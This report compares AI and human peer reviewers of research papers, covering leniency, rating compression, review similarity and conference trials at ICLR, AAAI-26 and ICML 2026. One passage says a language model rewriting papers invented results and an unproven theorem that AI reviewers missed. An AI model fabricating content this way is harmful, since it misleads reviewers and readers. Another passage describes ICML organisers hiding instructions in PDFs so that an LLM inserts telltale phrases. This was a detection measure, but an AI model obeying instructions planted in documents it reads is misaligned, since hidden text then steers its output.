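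However, GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7, regardless of what the human reviewers had thought. Scoring in such a narrow range, called rating compression, makes it hard to tell weak papers from strong ones.

Compressed scores create an apparent preference for LLM-assisted papers. In the ICLR data as a whole, human reviewers gave human-written papers 5.12 on average and LLM-assisted papers 4.15. A machine that gave every paper a 6.5 would score the first group 1.38 points higher than human reviewers did and the second group 2.35 points higher, a gap of 0.97. GPT-4o's gap was smaller. If the sampled papers resembled the rest, it must have scored the LLM-assisted papers slightly lower than the human-written ones, but by a smaller margin than human reviewers did.

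Accepted LLM-assisted and human-written papers were of similar quality. GPT-4o scored the LLM-assisted ones 0.67 points higher than human reviewers did, and the human-written ones 0.71 points higher. The difference between these gaps was not significant, and similar tests on mostly accepted papers from NeurIPS and ICML found no significant difference either.

Compression may be a worse problem for a conference than favouritism would be. If people who write weak papers use language models more often, a lenient reviewer will let more of those papers through even if it doesn't favour machine-written text. Sharma and colleagues criticise ICML's 2026 policy for this reason. It matches authors who accept LLM use with reviewers who also accept it, which could send the weakest papers to the most lenient reviewers.

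### Area chairs

Area chairs also use language models to help write meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and recommend a decision. By 2025, about 49% of ICLR meta-reviews were LLM-assisted. Among papers with the same average rating, reviewer disagreement and research area, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was LLM-assisted. For a paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a chance of about 55%.

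Area chairs following a model's generous advice can't explain this result, because GPT-4o was too harsh when it acted as an area chair. The team gave it the real reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide. It accepted 44 (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). GPT-4o had been too generous as a reviewer, but perhaps it lacked the context that a score of 8, which ICLR calls simply "accept", is very good by the conference's standards.

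Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use a model mainly to write acceptances, which need little argument, and write rejections themselves. More lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use one. Either way, the model would not have caused the higher acceptance rate. The team didn't examine whether LLM-assisted papers benefited more than others.

### Reviewers from 2026

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. The most careful test of 2026 models used research proposals instead of papers. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a graduate student or postdoc in the field write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. Three models from 2025 wrote plans for the same projects, given the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two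 AI reviewers then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

| Reviewer | Human plans | ChatGPT's plans | Claude's plans | DeepSeek's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.63 | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.66 | 4.16 | 4.41 |

The physicists rated human and machine plans almost identically on average. Both AI reviewers rated the machine plans about 0.9 points higher than the human plans, a large difference on a five-point scale. General leniency can't explain this, because the AI reviewers gave the human plans nearly the same scores as the physicists did. The AI reviewers also didn't favour their own makers' models. Claude gave Claude's plans the lowest scores of the three machine authors, and both AI reviewers ranked the four authors in the same order.

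Both AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as human or machine, while the physicists recognised 79% of the machine plans and 72% of the human ones, so recognition could be part of the cause. A simpler possible cause is the scoring guide, which gave top marks for precise lists of tools, realistic timelines and plans for handling risks. The machine plans tended to have long lists of tools and a standard paragraph on risk, which a reviewer applying the guide literally would reward and an experienced physicist might see as padding. There were only eight human plans, each one page long, so the result may not carry over to full papers.

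Evidence from a real conference, however, suggests that AI reviewers don't prefer AI-written papers. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 conference on AI scientists that received 82 AI-generated papers and 32 human-written ones. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. The AI reviewers gave the AI-generated papers lower average scores than the human-written ones, both among the papers that the experts accepted and among those they rejected. Pan and colleagues, who built the platform, conclude that the reviewers did not systematically favour machine writing. But accepted papers can still differ a lot in quality, so a reviewer biased towards machine-written papers may still score them lower if they are bad enough.

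### An experiment that could settle it

*LLM-REVal* and the study by Sharma and colleagues could both be right, because they tested different things. *LLM-REVal* had AI reviewers judge papers written entirely by a machine. Sharma and colleagues mostly compared reviewers who used a model for part of a review with reviewers who didn't, on papers that were partly machine-written. Their detector was also tuned to the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so some papers written with other models were probably counted as human-written, which would hide part of any preference.

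The studies also controlled for quality in different ways. Li, Gu and colleagues matched papers by topic and capped their results, but this doesn't ensure that the AI-written papers were as good as the human-written ones. They had human judgements of only the 15 most extreme pairs. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, which is more convincing, but their newest fully automated reviewer was GPT-4o.

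A better experiment would start with real results from finished studies, some weak and some strong. For each study, a researcher and a language model would each write a paper from the same results, and independent experts would check that the two versions made the same claims. Human and AI reviewers would then score the papers, with no reviewer seeing both versions of the same study.

The measure of bias would be the AI reviewers' average preference for the machine version minus the human reviewers'. For the research plans, the same calculation gives (4.47 − 3.59) − (3.51 − 3.52), or 0.89 points, for Claude Opus 4.8. Leniency towards weak papers would cancel out because it would raise the scores of both versions of a weak study equally. Using several models as both writers and reviewers would show whether each model favours its own text or they all prefer the same texts.

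This would isolate the effect of the writing. Testing whether AI reviewers also prefer machine-generated ideas would be harder, because the two papers would describe different research. Someone would have to actually run the machine's experiments and judge both papers without relying on another review, for example by checking whether their results replicate.

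## Leniency, similarity and sensitivity to style in AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers

Besides favoring machine-written text, an AI reviewer could be unfair to an author it knows nothing about by being too generous, making the same points about every paper, or rewarding a particular way of writing. ICLR 2026 is a good place to look for these habits because the conference publishes its reviews and language models wrote many of them. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers.

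Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, sorted the reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It labelled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei and colleagues, uses these labels and checks them against 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being machine-written. Pangram had labelled 50 of those fully AI-generated and two fully human, so it catches most of the reviews that people notice. The main figure for how often it mistakes human writing for AI text is Pangram's own estimate of one in 10,000. The labels also describe only the text, so they can't show whether a person or an AI chose the score.

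### Generous models and severe ones

The AI reviewers of 2025 gave much higher scores than human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. The models' scores averaged 7.3 and 6.1 respectively, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. On ICLR's scale, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a clear acceptance.

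*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 50 papers and three other models. GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.8, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave 7.9, and human reviewers again gave 4.3. Llama's average was 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones, so no threshold would make its scores useful. GPT-5's scores were also inflated, but they correlated at 0.62 with each paper's average human score, so they could have been of some use to an editor.

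The gap was smaller in the conference's real reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-labelled reviews gave scores about one point higher than human reviews did. Some reviewers may have lowered the model's score before submitting it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the model's effect, because people who hand their reviewing to a model may be more lenient to begin with.

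If every paper got the extra point, none would be at a disadvantage. But only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so only the papers that happened to get one of those reviews benefited. For a paper with four reviews, one inflated review raises the average by a quarter of a point. In the terms used here, that is mostly noise, unless some kinds of paper are more likely than others to get AI-generated reviews.

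By 2026 it was no longer safe to say that AI reviewers are lenient. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among rejected papers, posters and orals (papers chosen for talks). The table shows the median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
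| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Only Gemini rated papers more generously than human reviewers across all groups of papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude rated rejected papers and posters about the same as human reviewers did, and rated the best papers more harshly.

Later models were stricter than human reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models score papers submitted to ICLR 2027 on that year's four-point scale, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 82% of the papers a 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, released in September, gave 12% of them those scores. Human reviewers did so in 31% of their reviews. Google's models shifted about as far, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. On larger random samples, the drop was 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for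 Gemini.

The newer Claude model was more severe than the older one mostly in that it listed more weaknesses. After the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative wording, the newer model's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older model's. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support in the text for 83% of the newer model's and 87% of the older model's, so the extra severity doesn't seem to come from invented faults.

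Leniency depends on the setup as well as the model version. Gemini 4 Argon gave accept-side ratings to 33% of Guo's papers, but it rated 80% of papers "weak accept" or higher in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which used different papers and a different review form. Models also vary widely outside machine learning. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

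A journal that switched models halfway through the year would therefore treat its spring and autumn authors very differently, even if each model applied the same standard to every paper.

### Which scores predict acceptance?

Baumann and colleagues argue that human scores carry more information than AI scores because they predict ICLR's decisions better. They measure this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

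This comparison is partly circular. Area chairs read the human scores before deciding, so those scores may predict the decision because they helped to cause it. Area chairs also saw the AI-labelled reviews, which gave those reviews some of the same advantage. But area chairs may have given less weight to reviews they suspected a machine had written, in which case the lower AUC would partly measure the area chairs' distrust.

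There is also a simpler problem, which is that most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is steadier than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751. The gap therefore fell by more than half, from 0.112 to 0.047, even without correcting for the circularity.

Models that took no part in the decisions give a cleaner test. Guo ran some on a set of 40 ICLR 2026 papers, leaving out any that a model recognised. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings reached an AUC of 0.84, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.49 and 0.51, about the level of chance. When Guo instead asked what percentile each paper belonged in, the AUCs rose to 0.92 for Argon, 0.66 for Sol and 0.72 for Astra. The set is small and deliberately includes very strong and very weak papers, so these figures aren't comparable with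 the 0.822 for human reviewers. They do show that the GPT models could distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones better than their ratings suggested.

The cause is rating compression, which Sharma and colleagues had already found in the much older GPT-4o. In Guo's main sample, the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while people gave those ratings in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. Compression hurts the best papers most. Four of the models reviewed the same 12 prize-winning papers, and six of those papers got a 1 or a 2 from all four. Similarly, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that people reliably rated the orals above the posters, but none of their three models did.

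### How alike are the reviews?

Conferences ask several people to review a paper because they notice different things. To measure how far AI reviewers do this, Baumann and colleagues turned each review into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the reviews discuss similar things in similar language. For a paper p with m reviews r₁ to rₘ, the similarity within the paper is the average over all pairs:

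IntraSim(p) = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), for all i < j

A second measure, InterSim, is the same kind of average over pairs of reviews of different papers. A high InterSim is more concerning than a high IntraSim, because different papers should get different reviews, while reviews of the same paper could be similar simply because the reviewers all understood it.

For the 60 papers in the experiment, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper (IntraSim) was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. The gap grew when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, where human reviews averaged 0.658 and AI reviews 0.835. Between reviews of different papers, the similarity was 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

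In the real ICLR reviews, the effect was much weaker. The average similarity across papers was 0.486 for AI-labelled reviews and 0.467 for the rest. A random pair of AI-labelled reviews would be more alike than a random pair of the others only about 58% of the time. Part of this difference comes from length, because AI-labelled reviews were longer. Among reviews of similar length, the figures were 0.480 and 0.471.

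The most likely reason for the difference is that the experiment used two models with one set of instructions, whereas real reviewers used many models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues accept that this inflates their experimental figures. Instructions also make human reviews more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) notes that the overlap between ICLR reviews rose in 2023, when the form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. But a conference that runs its own AI reviewer would probably use one or two models and one set of instructions, so the experiment may be the better guide to how similar its reviews would be.

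Embeddings can't tell whether two reviews make the same criticism or merely sound alike. For that, someone has to compare the criticisms themselves.

### What AI reviewers praise and criticise

Abdulhai and colleagues summarised the strengths and weaknesses in the real ICLR 2026 reviews and found that the AI-generated ones focused less on a paper's clarity, relevance and impact, and more on whether the work could be reproduced, scaled up and put to practical use. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses in their reviews by theme. Missing comparisons with existing methods (baselines) came up more often in the AI reviews, and computing costs came up more often in the human ones.

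In the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues studied, requests for clarification or changes to the text were also more common from human reviewers, while requests for further experiments or analyses were more common from the models. Human reviewers attached a recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they raised, compared with 100% for GPT-5. GPT-5's ICLR reviews were about 3,400 words long, against 450 for a human review.

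Because its reviews were so long, GPT-5 covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another person did. When Fichtl and colleagues allowed each reviewer the same number of points, it did about as well as a person. It was also more likely to raise concerns counted as essential (46%) than minor ones (12%).

These patterns favour some kinds of work but not particular authors, since a reviewer who asks everyone for more baselines is applying one standard. Further experiments are easier for a company with spare computing power than for a small university group, and the models were less likely than people to mention concerns about computing costs. If authors have to satisfy such requests to get published, the burden will fall more heavily on small groups, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

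### Higher scores without new science

Baumann and colleagues also compared AI reviewers' scores for 60 papers before and after a language model rewrote them without adding experiments. The scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale, more than twice the largest rough estimate (0.18) for the effect of a prestigious university in the ICLR identity audit. The increase is also large relative to the narrow range of scores that many models use.

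Part of the increase may be deserved, since clear writing is one of ICLR's criteria. But the team also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented results and another a theorem without a proof. At least some of the increase may therefore have come from fabrication that the AI reviewer failed to notice.

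The experiment shows that these AI reviewers respond to changes in the text alone, but it has no human comparison, so it leaves open whether they do so more than people. People might also prefer the rewritten papers, as Laurito and colleagues' research assistants liked GPT-4's abstracts, and they might miss the same inventions. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which would fit self-preference because GPT models had rewritten the papers.

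*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that the gap between AI and human scores also varied with the length of a paper's title and the density of its formulas, in all four model setups it tested. These are correlations, and papers with many formulas differ from others in more than appearance.

AI reviewers don't necessarily favour the same prose. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two models trained to predict whether ICLR would accept a paper. They largely agreed on which papers were better, but barely agreed on which rewordings of a single paragraph improved a paper. Changing only the blank space moved both models' scores. So some sensitivity to style is noise, which would not consistently favour any author. The 0.45-point increase is different because it appeared with reviewers from two companies.

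### Does a model repeat its own score?

If a model scores the same paper differently each time, its decisions depend partly on chance. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland, which had several models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

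Voss is too harsh in saying that a reviewer who gives a paper a 6 one week and a 7 the next fails at "the most basic task", because ten identical scores in a row is a very demanding test. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass it for about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). The less steady models need only have given their usual score about 90% of the time to get their results. All ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

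Other tests also found that models were mostly consistent when they reviewed a paper twice. The two most consistent models in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* changed their rating between two reviews of a paper in 5% and 6% of cases. When Guo ran four models a second time on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection, depending on the model. At NeurIPS in 2021, two human committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of papers. One model reviewing twice is almost certainly more consistent than two groups of people, although a fairer comparison would have the same people review a paper twice without remembering the first review.

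On the consistency claim, then, AI reviewers do well, although rating compression makes it easier for them to repeat a score.

### Why agreement is not impartiality

Different AI reviewers also agree with one another more than people do. In the 60-paper experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, while those of the papers' human reviewers correlated at 0.14. AI and human scores correlated at 0.15, so the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

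GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated with each other at 0.49, and with individual human reviewers at 0.26 and 0.12 respectively. Human reviewers correlated with each other at 0.14. If the models agreed only because of things human reviewers also respond to, their correlation should have been about 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14, or 0.22. More than half of their agreement therefore seems to come from something human reviewers don't respond to, which could be a real quality that people overlook or a shared mistake. Sixty papers are too few to be confident about the exact share.

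A mistake that AI reviewers share does far more harm than their low disagreement suggests. Suppose a conference accepts any paper that averages at least 6, and two papers both deserve a 6.2, but one has polished prose and the other has plain prose. Human reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, but they ignore the prose. AI reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but they all take half a point off for plain prose.

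| Panel | Chance of acceptance, polished paper | Chance of acceptance, plain paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 human reviewers | 58% | 58% |
| 16 human reviewers | 66% | 66% |
| 4 AI reviewers | 79% | 12% |
| 16 AI reviewers | 95% | 1% |

Averaging n reviews divides the independent errors by √n but doesn't reduce the deduction that all the AI reviewers share. With four AI reviewers, the plain paper averages 5.7, give or take 0.25, so it rarely reaches 6. Of ten such papers, the human panels would accept about six and the AI panels about one. With sixteen AI reviewers, the spread halves and the paper almost never gets in. Yet the AI panel would seem fairer to anyone who looked only at the spread of scores, because its reviewers nearly always agree.

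Unlike the invented human reviewers, real ones share prejudices too, as Huber and colleagues showed with the Nobel laureate's name, and averaging doesn't remove those either. The human panel of four also rejects 42% of papers that deserve acceptance. If the AI reviewers' shared deduction were 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the AI panel would be much better for both authors. The argument depends on how large the shared errors are. Baumann and colleagues make it in general terms and don't measure their size.

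There is some evidence that AI reviewers are substantially lenient, and that averaging repeated reviews reduces noise but not leniency. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) averaged up to five runs of GPT-4o Mini, which saw only the abstracts. Going from one run to five improved its ranking of the papers, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. But with a fixed cut-off of 6, its agreement with the real outcomes stayed at 0.046, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

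Using models from different companies has limited benefit. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a December 2026 study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, but its eight reviews together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings converged but did not get closer to the human ratings.

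Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. Still, the models could all agree with each other and differ from the people who ran the conference.

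## AI reviews compared with human reviews at AAAI-26, ICML 2026 and Harvard

In most of the experiments described so far, a model reviewed papers that a conference or journal had already reviewed. Two large conferences have since tested AI on papers that were still under review, and two researchers at Harvard have compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts. The results are good evidence about the quality of AI reviews but much weaker evidence about bias, because a reviewer can be accurate and thorough and still be unfair.

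Suppose Paper A comes from a famous university and Paper B from an unknown one, and each has ten real weaknesses. A reviewer points out three of Paper A's weaknesses and eight of Paper B's. All eleven criticisms are correct, so checking them against the papers would turn up no errors. Paper B's author might even praise the review for its thoroughness. Only someone who compares the two reviews and knows that the papers were equally good could see the bias.

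### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The organisers of AAAI-26, the 2026 AAAI conference, gave every paper that reached full review one AI review, 22,977 in all. Reviewing was double-blind, and each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace a human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

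*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. It converted each PDF to text and gave both versions to a language model, which examined the paper's story (how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five separate stages. At each stage the model had access to its earlier findings. It could run Python code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web to judge significance. The model then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies, and revised it. A person inspected possible problems flagged by a further automated check, such as a review that revealed who the authors were.

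To test whether the stages helped, the team had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model simply asked to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The team did not give human reviewers the same test, so these figures don't show whether the system catches more errors than they do.

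### Seeming objective and being impartial

The organisers also surveyed authors and committee members about individual AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). On the other three, respondents thought that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice.

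Many respondents thought AI and human reviews caught different things. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

Those comments also praised the AI reviews for being more objective and consistent than human ones. They are the survey's closest evidence on bias, but they record impressions. An author sees the reviews of their own paper and cannot know how the system would have treated the same paper from someone else. The system also wrote every review with the same template and even tone, which could make it seem impartial whether or not it was.

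Some respondents valued the AI review as a safeguard against malicious reviewers. This is a better argument, because a reviewer who wants a rival's paper rejected has no obvious way to make the organisers' AI system review it harshly too. But this advantage over human reviewers applies only to bias that comes from self-interest. Human reviewers can also favour a famous author without any personal motive, as the experiment with the Nobel laureate suggested.

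The pilot could not show whether the system favoured famous authors. The organisers had removed the names, and although a web search might sometimes have found a paper's preprint with the names on it, nobody varied the names to test their effect. There were also no AI scores to compare. Because every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews had affected decisions. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

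The survey has weaknesses as a measure of quality. Responding was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Authors submitted 575 responses about AI reviews, or about one for every 40 papers. They supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare authors with committee members.

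When Biswas and colleagues separated the two groups, the AI reviews' advantages were larger among authors. One possible reason is that human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected, whereas AI reviews only offered advice. Resentment at rejection can't be the whole explanation, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

### Random assignment at ICML 2026

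ICML 2026 had the comparison group that AAAI-26 lacked. The conference received 24,661 submissions and had two policies on LLMs. One banned reviewers from using them. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the ban for their own papers, and reviewers could say which policy they preferred.

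In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy and moved them to the ban. The table compares these papers with the rest.

| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
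| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clear. The papers in the right-hand column could also have some reviewers who were under the ban, which makes the two groups more alike than you would expect from their labels. The team therefore also randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, those who could use an LLM gave scores 0.002 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points.

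Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher when the policy allowed LLMs, by 0.08 points on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared after the team adjusted for review length, and a comparison of reviews of the same papers showed no difference in quality.

### What the rule-breaking does to the result

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Of those who were allowed limited use, 36.5% reported doing something the policy explicitly prohibited, such as asking the model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught. The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs that made an LLM insert two telltale phrases into its output, and they rejected 497 papers written by 398 reviewers who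 had broken the ban.

Rule-breaking weakens the experiment because it makes the two groups behave more alike. Suppose using an LLM raises a reviewer's scores by 0.5 points. If everyone who was allowed to use one did so, and nobody else did, the groups' average scores would differ by the full 0.5 points. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban used an LLM, so the difference would shrink to 0.5 × (0.915 − 0.225), or about 0.35 points. An experiment this size would still detect that easily.

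The text of the reviews suggests a smaller difference between the groups. Pangram's software classified 48.2% of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the other group. If that gap of 12.8 percentage points is the difference in how many reviewers let a model influence their reviews, then raising the scores in those reviews by the same half-point would change the average by only 0.06 points, which is within the margin of error.

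Kim, Deng and colleagues correctly point out that the policy did change how much reviewers used LLMs, so non-compliance can't fully explain the near-zero result. The experiment is good evidence that letting reviewers use an LLM, mostly for reading and polishing, doesn't shift their scores much, but it is poor evidence about reviewers who let a model write the review. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR gave human-written papers scores about a quarter of a point higher than human reviews of the same papers did. The same could be true at ICML without showing up in this comparison.

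Even with perfect compliance, the experiment would not have tested AI reviewers, because neither policy let a model judge a paper. The scores in the table are also averages over all authors, so if LLMs had made reviewers kinder to well-known groups and harsher to others, the average might not have changed. Because the policies were assigned at random, it would be fairly easy to check whether their effect differed between papers from famous and little-known universities.

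### Paid experts against Claude

Human reviewers are often tired and unpaid, so an AI reviewer that beats them may not be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set a higher standard by comparing AI reviews with those from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. The experts read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

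The study used all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews in total. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript in two ways. In the "matched" version, it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and no additional tools. In the "tuned" version, it received a prompt written for the purpose and searched the web about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper without knowing which was which. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and in the other two the choice depended on the order. The human review never won. (One figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead of 132.)

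The AI reviews also did better in each of seven areas, including methods, framing and the discussion of figures. Their lead in one area, the use of sources, depended heavily on web access. Claude won every comparison in that area when it could search the web but only 62% when it couldn't, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs each and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review practically every time, so its 87% agreement with the editors only reflects how often they preferred the AI review. A judge that always chose the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with them equally often. 新智元 presents it as notable that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with each other (80%).

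### Fewer false claims

A reader may prefer a review that is fluent but wrong, so King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews described the manuscripts accurately. They had a model split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into claims and compare each claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer said a robustness test was missing when the paper included one.

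| | Claude's reviews, without web access | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 1,039 | 956 |
| Incorrect | 57 (5.5%) | 152 (15.9%) |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 37.1% | 64.2% |

The checking seems to have been reliable. 新智元 reports that people rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which had been unfair to Claude. The researchers also inserted 258 claims they had altered to be false, and the model caught every one.

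This is the study's most impressive result, partly because it depends little on taste. It might also bear on fairness, because a reviewer who reads carefully has less need to rely on an author's reputation, and careless reading does more harm to authors who don't get the benefit of the doubt. But this is speculation, and the reviewer in the example at the start of this section made no false claims.

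### Could the judge have preferred AI writing?

An AI judge may favor AI reviews because language models may prefer machine-written text. To address this, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing their points. According to 新智元, the rewritten reviews still didn't win a single comparison, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude and GPT models alternated as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging.

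These checks make it unlikely that prose style or length explains the result, but they don't rule out a shared preference about content. If both companies' models prefer reviews that cover every aspect of a paper, GPT-5.5 will favor Claude's reviews for doing so, and rewording a human review that concentrates on one serious flaw won't change that. Swapping the judges doesn't solve this either, because the models may all have the same preference.

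The editors are a better check on shared preferences, but each judged only ten pairs and had not read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but not easily whether it had missed the paper's main problem. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 had the manuscripts and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

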